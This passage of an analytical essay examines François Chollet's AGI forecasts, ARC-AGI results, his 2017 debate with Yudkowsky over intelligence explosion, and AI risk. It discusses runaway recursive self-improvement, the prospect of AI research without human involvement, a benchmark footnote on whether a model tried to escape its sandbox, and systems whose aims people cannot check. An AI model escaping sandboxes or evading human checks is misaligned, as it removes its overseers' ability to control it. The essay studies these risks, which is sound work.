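| ARC-AGI-3 fell six months early and later progress keeps to the old pace | Mid-2029 to mid-2032 |
| Everything still to come also takes half as long | Spring 2028 to late 2029 |

Neither row is Chollet's own forecast. The second row follows from the first only if speed on ARC-AGI-3 is a good guide to speed on everything else, including whatever ARC-AGI-4 and its successors test. The announced date for ARC-AGI-4 keeps to one test a year. Chollet's marker for AGI is ARC-AGI-6 or -7, so by that marker the forecast would hardly move unless AGI now comes at an earlier test.

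In his February post, Chollet also warned that scores would rise quickly if the big companies directly targeted the benchmark, as he believed they had with ARC-AGI-2. If OpenAI did that, some of the early success reflects the company's focus on the benchmark. But Semafor reported that Chollet had promised to count any rapid improvement as real progress toward AGI, so it would have been odd for him to leave his forecast date unchanged.

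Astra's efficiency, which Pixel Magazine also mentions, is a better reason for the revision than its high score. Chollet had apparently expected a high score within a year, so an early one changes only the timing, but ARC Prize had not expected the low move counts at all.

### Other forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects faster progress than Chollet does. Kokotajlo's forecast had previously moved toward Chollet's dates. According to BTW Media's *Former OpenAI researcher revises AGI timeline pushing superintelligence hopes into the 2030s*, he had put fully autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence at around 2034. The group's latest update, which Shapira links to in the November 2026 podcast episode *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027*, moves its forecast of an intelligence explosion back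 to 2027. An intelligence explosion is a hypothesized runaway process in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster.

The group is forecasting an intelligence explosion, while Chollet is forecasting AGI, by which he means a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person. An intelligence explosion requires AI that is very good at AI research, a field with plenty of training material and many results that a computer can check. Chollet's account of reasoning models allows for automation in such a field well before AGI. But the forecasts still conflict, because an intelligence explosion would probably produce AGI in his sense before 2030.

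The two also respond to different evidence. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* discusses growth in AI companies' revenue, METR's chart of the length of tasks models can complete, and signs that AI had begun to build itself. Shapira's episode covers a METR report that estimated progress at Anthropic to be about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for most of it. That bears directly on a forecast about automated research. Chollet has tied his dates to performance on unfamiliar puzzles, so he could accept all of this evidence and keep his date.

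In a reply to Chollet, Elon Musk called Chollet's timeline conservative and said he expects AI to "beat all fields" by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. According to the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal, Musk was answering a 2021 prediction that nearly every branch of science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years, which would be 2031 to 2041. That prediction was about scientists coming to depend on computing, which could happen without AGI, so the exchange doesn't show that the two disagreed about AGI.

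The newspaper reports that in 2024 Musk expected AI to be smarter than any individual person by the end of 2025, and that in January 2026 he expected this by the end of 2026 or 2027. His date therefore moved later and the wait stayed at one or two years, although the newspaper describes his dates as moving steadily closer. By contrast, Chollet's forecast date for AGI has stayed the same or moved earlier.

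Greg Brockman of OpenAI may think AGI has already arrived. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* quotes him at Astra's launch as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A company could in principle meet that definition by training a model at great expense on one occupation after another. Chollet would not count the result as AGI, though he told Patel in 2024 that memorization could automate almost any job that stays the same. His later date for AGI therefore doesn't imply that he expects work to be automated later.

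It is also doubtful that Astra meets the charter's definition. Tech Trenches points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. According to Latent Space's digest, Astra scored about 80 rating points lower than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's version of that test.

### What it would take to score them

None of the forecasts above comes with a probability. "About five years" could mean that Chollet gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2030, that 2030 was the single most likely year, or that he was fairly sure of it. These would lead to very different scores. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030:

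```
probability given 50%:   (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25
probability given 90%:   (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81
```

Chollet's words fit both, and may also fit someone who thought AGI had a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and a good chance in the few years after. Without a probability, a reader can only judge whether the date was roughly right, and even that is hard because "the early 2030s" is imprecise.

There is also no agreed way to tell whether AGI has arrived. If models saturate ARC-AGI-7 in 2030 and ARC Prize begins work on an eighth test, AGI should be here by the marker Chollet gave in March 2026, but not by his December 2024 criterion, because people can still think of tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. He has also argued, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, that true AGI should not need task-specific human guidance. That is reasonable,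 but it adds another condition on which the judges, presumably including Chollet, could disagree.

His short-range forecasts are easier to check. He was right about o3 and ARC-AGI-2, but he underestimated how soon models would do well on two of his own tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3. Two misses are a small sample, but if he is making the same mistake about AGI, it will come sooner than he expects. He may instead underestimate only how fast companies can master a particular test format, in which case the misses are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

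Chollet could fix much of this by also stating the probability that, at the end of 2030, ARC Prize will still be able to build a test on which members of the public beat the best AI system. The foundation already recruits members of the public to try its tests. Anyone could check the forecast, though the outcome would depend partly on how hard the foundation tried to build such a test.

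## Whether the revision changed his view of AI risk

Chollet has moved his AGI date closer twice since o3, but he doesn't seem to have become more worried about AI. He had another reason for calm besides the weakness of language models. In 2017, before any large language models existed, he argued that even a very intelligent machine would not improve itself at a runaway pace, and the scores of o3 and Astra are weak evidence on that question.

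### The 2017 essay

The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. Designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task could also design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind.

Chollet attacked this argument in "The implausibility of intelligence explosion", an essay from late 2017. He began by claiming that intelligence depends on its situation. He wrote that a human mind specializes in the problem of being human, that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up in the wild can't learn language when they return. He thought "general" intelligence did not exist, and cited the no free lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method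 does better than chance across all possible problems.

If so, nobody could make a system more and more intelligent by improving its brain alone. Chollet pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve the great open problems. He inferred that a superhuman AI in a human body would probably achieve no more than a smart person, because surroundings hold gifted people back. He made the same point to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2019, in a passage that AI Podcast Clips published as *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*. He said that Einstein became Einstein because a genius met a big problem at the right time, and that many people today are probably just as gifted but never meet theirs.

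Chollet also thought that only civilization as a whole could build AI. Billions of people had been accumulating books, mathematics and computers for thousands of years, and he expected this process to produce machines more intelligent than any single person. But he thought such a machine, like a single person, could not design something more intelligent than itself. It would add to the collective effort, which would continue at roughly the same pace.

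His last argument was that feedback need not cause explosive growth. Scientists use the results of science to do more science, empires use conquered land to conquer more, and investors reinvest their gains. He wrote that none of these grows explosively, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. He judged that physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

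In the full interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*, he says he "got a lot of flak" for questioning the idea.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded that works on the risks of advanced AI. He claimed only that Chollet's arguments failed to rule out an intelligence explosion, and did not try to prove that one would happen.

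His objection to the no free lunch argument was that the theorem averages over every possible world, including worlds without patterns, where experience teaches nothing. He illustrated this with two ways of predicting a coin that may be biased. One always gives heads a 73% chance. The other, Laplace's rule of succession, starts from ignorance and learns from the record:

```
chance that the next toss is heads = (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)
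```

| True chance of heads | Fixed rule | Laplace's rule, first toss | Laplace's rule after 200 typical tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73% | 50% | 72.8% |
| 7% | 73% | 50% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 73% | 50% | 50% |

The fixed rule is perfect for one coin and bad for the others. Laplace's rule soon does almost as well on that coin and can learn any other. But it can't learn the pattern in a sequence that strictly alternates heads and tails, which a person notices at once, so the person is more general still. None of them would succeed in every conceivable world, but the explosion argument requires only that some learners be more general than others in our world, which is clearly true.

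Yudkowsky has the better argument in this exchange, and Chollet's later work is consistent with it. Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence refers to a scope of tasks, which can be wider or narrower, and the purpose of ARC Prize is to measure progress toward general intelligence.

The octopus argument is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky accepted that a mind needs some experience to master a new body or subject, but asked how much. If an AI can learn to use the octopus's body in three days, needing experience hardly slows it down. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that had just learned to play Go far better than any person by playing against itself for three days. But Go is a favorable case, because a computer can play an enormous number of games in that time. An AI researcher, human or not, has to train a model and wait to find out whether a new training method works. Astra's low move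 counts in ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but those games also respond to every move immediately.

His reply about gifted people was that all human brains are nearly the same machine, so we can learn little from their differences about what a different machine could do. Even the smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but that doesn't show that humans can't reach the Moon. This argument seems right. The patent clerk is also a poor analogy for AI because a company that owned a genius-level system could run many copies of it and give each one a big problem.

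Yudkowsky answered the argument from civilization with a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated online, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky thought the crowd did badly because people exchange ideas slowly, through speech, so an AI might not need a thousand times one brain's computing power to beat a thousand brains. The game is decent evidence about thinking in groups, but not about the chip factories and electricity that AI development also needs.

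### How much a bottleneck slows things down

Chollet overstated his case when he wrote that recursively improving systems can't achieve exponential progress in practice. World GDP is a counterexample, as Yudkowsky pointed out. But Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear. He blamed human bureaucracies for this and did not expect a single unified AI to have the same problem.

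He also accepted that bottlenecks exist, and made rough guesses about their size. If AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster, he thought progress might speed up only 50 times. If only their computers ran 1,000 times faster, it would speed up by a factor of 5 at most. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, makes it possible to work out what those guesses imply. If a share *s* of the work can't go any faster, and the rest goes *k* times faster, then:

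```
overall speed-up = 1 / ( s + (1 − s) / k )

k = 1,000,  s = 2%:    1 / (0.02 + 0.00098)  ≈ 48
k = 1,000,  s = 20%:   1 / (0.20 + 0.0008)   ≈ 5
```

A 50-fold speed-up means that about 2% of the work stays at its old pace, and a fivefold one means that about 20% does. Chollet's position amounts to saying that this share is large, though he gave no figure. A fivefold speed-up would still compress ten years of AI progress into two, and a 50-fold one would compress it into about ten weeks. Yudkowsky called the mistake of treating any limit as a safe one "bounded, therefore harmless".

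The essay therefore gives fairly good reasons to doubt that a single program could far surpass humanity overnight, but much weaker reasons for Chollet's other claim, that progress will stay at its present speed. Boaz Barak's position in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017) does not depend on either claim. He thought technology might destroy us, but that treating algorithms as a new species did not help in thinking about the danger.

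### The danger Chollet did see

Chollet was worried about AI in 2018, but mainly about the people who use it. That March he posted a long Twitter thread, which Morlock Elloi (2018) copied to a mailing list in *Please show some conscience*. He wrote that people increasingly live online, and that opaque social media algorithms decide which articles they read, whose opinions they see and who gives them feedback. He thought this would shape people a great deal over many years.

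He developed the thread into an essay, "What worries me about AI". According to Shivar's *Understanding Persuasion in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chollet thought the main near- and medium-term danger was how companies and governments would use AI. He argued that the human mind is highly vulnerable to simple patterns of social manipulation. One is identity reinforcement, which ties a message to a group the audience already identifies with. Advertisers have used it since the first ads.

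To see what AI adds to this old trick, suppose a company wants some of its users to oppose a new law. Its software shows each of them different posts, records which ones change what that person likes and shares, and then shows more posts like those. Nobody has to understand why a post works. The software needs only data about many people and control over what they see, not fluid intelligence or the ability to improve itself.

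Chollet thought Facebook was uniquely dangerous. Nautilus quotes him saying it was the only company "where the product is an opaque algorithmic newsfeed" and that it had run large-scale experiments on people's moods and opinions. He worked at the time for Google, whose YouTube also recommends videos by algorithm, so the word "only" deserves some caution. A year later, he still considered mass manipulation the real risk, rather than a singularity, according to Summify's *François Chollet*, an automatic summary of the Fridman interview.

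In 2023, when warnings that AI could cause human extinction were in the news, Chollet wrote on Twitter that no existing AI model or technique posed such a risk, even if scaled up.

### Two supports, and which one gave way

By 2024, Chollet had two independent reasons for not fearing a machine that escapes human control. His 2023 remark relied on the claim that the models of the day had no fluid intelligence and would not gain any by being made larger. His 2017 essay argued that bottlenecks would prevent runaway improvement in any intelligent system.

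o3 knocked out most of the first support. In a 2025 post that Willison collected, Chollet himself described failing ARC-AGI-1 as a sign of "near-total inability to adapt" and passing it as a sign of non-zero fluid intelligence. Astra weakened the claim further, by learning unfamiliar games without instructions. His narrower view, that models reason well only where their training reaches, offers little comfort, because it leaves room for automated AI research.

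Neither result is much evidence about how fast AI could improve AI. That depends on things that a puzzle or a game doesn't measure, such as how long experiments take, how much useful data is left and how quickly factories can deliver chips. A model could score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and speed up research only slightly, or be hopeless at the games and still speed it up a good deal by writing code.

The evidence that does bear on the second support comes mostly from the AI companies. On September 6, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that models would soon be able to improve themselves without human intervention. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. OpenAI also published an account of how coding agents had changed its researchers' work, and Willison joked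 that recursive self-improvement had become its new AGI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, in an essay quoted in akiranin's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*

These are forecasts by people whose companies profit from the belief that their products are extraordinary, though such warnings also invite regulation. The METR report's estimate that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before is better evidence, because it concerns something that has already happened. By Amdahl's law, the pace would double if AI did half the work instantly and the other half took as long as before. A doubling contradicts Chollet's claim that better brains would not affect the pace, but it is consistent with large bottlenecks.

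Other writers expect those bottlenecks to hold for some time. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* makes this argument about data, and notes that AI systems still work as assistants to human programmers. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that the new tools have changed how people work but questions whether models can therefore keep accelerating progress on their own.

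### What a runaway would require

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) works out the mathematics of such a feedback loop, and its main result supports Chollet's position. The key quantity is the generation time, or how long one trip around the loop takes. Suppose the first generation takes a year and research ability starts at 1.

| Effect of each generation | Length of each generation | Ability after four generations | Time taken |
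|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 | 1 year | 5 | 4 years |
| Doubles ability | 1 year | 16 | 4 years |
| Multiplies it by 2, then 3, then 4, then 5 | 1 year | 120 | 4 years |
| Doubles ability | Half the previous one | 16 | Under 2 years |

The first row shows the steady progress that Chollet expected, and the second shows exponential growth. Growth in the third row is faster than exponential, but ability is still finite at every date. Only the last row gives a true runaway, because its generations take 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which adds up to 2, so an unlimited number would fit into two years.

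The paper shows that this kind of growth is impossible unless the generation time falls rapidly toward zero. That seems unlikely while each new model needs a long training run on physical chips, so Chollet was probably right to reject the literal explosion. But the growth in the third row doesn't require the generation time to fall this way, and it would take AI from modest to overwhelming within a few years. The paper calls this type of growth important but neglected.

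### What he has said since December 2024

The clearest sign of Chollet's present view is a social media post, probably from April 2026, which Towell quotes and criticizes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet objected to people who imagine that a future AI will have "10,000 IQ". He wrote, "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound." He compared increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than building a tower higher, and said that beyond some point any improvement is marginal.

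Such a bound does exist in simple cases. In the invented flip puzzle, three different rules fit the first example, so no solver could tell from that example alone which was correct. No learner can do better than to draw every justified conclusion from its experience. According to Towell, Chollet thinks people are already close to this limit.

This is a new argument for his second premise. In 2017 he held that general intelligence did not exist and that a mind's environment limits what it can do. Now he treats intelligence as one measurable quantity, in line with his 2019 definition, and argues that it can't go much higher than the human level. He reached this same conclusion more than a year after conceding that models can adapt.

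The argument has a gap because a system's power depends only partly on how efficiently it learns. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person but thought 100 times faster would do a century's thinking in a year. According to Towell, Chollet answers that people can get most of a machine's advantages in speed, memory and recall from external tools. Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 variables, but a person can consider only about seven of them at once. He cites AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which solved a problem that scientists with supercomputers had worked on for decades.

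Astra's low move counts also make the premise doubtful. The best people may be much closer to the limit than the median tester, but at least in these games, the typical person had a lot of room to improve.

Towell also raises a danger that remains even if intelligence is bounded. People might build systems whose reasoning they can't follow, and then they couldn't check what those systems were aiming at. Using other AI tools to check them wouldn't solve the problem, since somebody has to be able to check the tools. People can often verify an answer without understanding how a machine found it, as Towell admits for proteins, but there may be no such test for a general system that acts in the world.

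In its analysis of Astra, ARC Prize said it was interested in testing recursive self-improvement. This fits poorly with Chollet's 2017 essay, in which he argued that civilization was already improving itself recursively and that smarter machines would make no qualitative difference. If ARC Prize plans to measure this ability in AI systems, it presumably thinks the ability could matter, though not necessarily that it is dangerous. It discusses the ability only as a question for benchmark designers, and mentions risky behavior only in a footnote, which reports that Astra showed no sign of trying to break out of the sandbox, the sealed environment in which it ran code. A good test would give Chollet evidence on the second support, which none of his benchmarks has provided so far.

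Chollet doesn't appear to have made any prominent statement since December 2024 about most other AI risks, including autonomous weapons, surveillance and the effect on jobs, although he had discussed jobs with Patel in June 2024. He also doesn't seem to have responded to the 2026 calls to slow down. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Chollet had left Google by then, so the fact that he didn't support it means little.

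### Should a closer date have worried him?

No safety researcher seems to have challenged Chollet in print for moving his AGI date forward without becoming more worried, but the objection is easy to reconstruct from their general arguments. If AGI is five years away instead of ten, governments and researchers have half as long to work out how to control it. Chollet has also twice underestimated how fast models would master his own tests. And he had been calm partly because he believed models couldn't adapt. Losing that reason should normally make him somewhat more worried, since his other reason, the argument about bottlenecks, was never certain.

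A comment in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *LLMs won't lead to AGI* shows how much some skeptics had relied on the first reason. The commenter argued that much of the case for working on AI safety assumes that current methods plus more scale are enough for AGI, or rests on work that assumes it. He found this implausible, so he did not accept the case. Chollet's concession about o3 partly supports him, since scale alone was not enough. But companies found the missing step within months by extending the current methods, so anyone who had dismissed the risk on these grounds had good reason to reconsider.

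The best reply on Chollet's behalf is that when AGI arrives and how dangerous it is are separate questions, though as far as is known he hasn't said this publicly. In 2017 he already assumed that civilization would create superhuman AI, but he argued that it would be one more contributor to a process with many bottlenecks. That argument applies equally whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2034. He defines AGI as a system that learns efficiently, which doesn't require it to have its own goals or want power, so he can expect AGI soon without expecting it to turn on anyone. He could add that the mathematics of feedback loops has since made a literal intelligence explosion look less likely.

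This reply shows that he wasn't inconsistent, but it is a weaker reason for calm. A shorter wait matters even if the danger is no greater, because people need time to prepare for a powerful technology whether or not it leads to runaway self-improvement. A system can also do damage without wanting power, by pursuing a badly specified goal that someone gave it. And the reply depends entirely on the bottlenecks, while the best evidence suggests that AI has already begun to speed up AI research.

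His silence about manipulation is more surprising than his silence about extinction. In 2018 he feared what companies and governments could do with software that only chose which posts people saw. Language models can also write the posts and answer each reader individually. Since o3, by his own account, they can adapt to new situations. His arguments about bottlenecks and the limits of intelligence don't apply to this danger, and the reasons he gave for worrying about it have become stronger.
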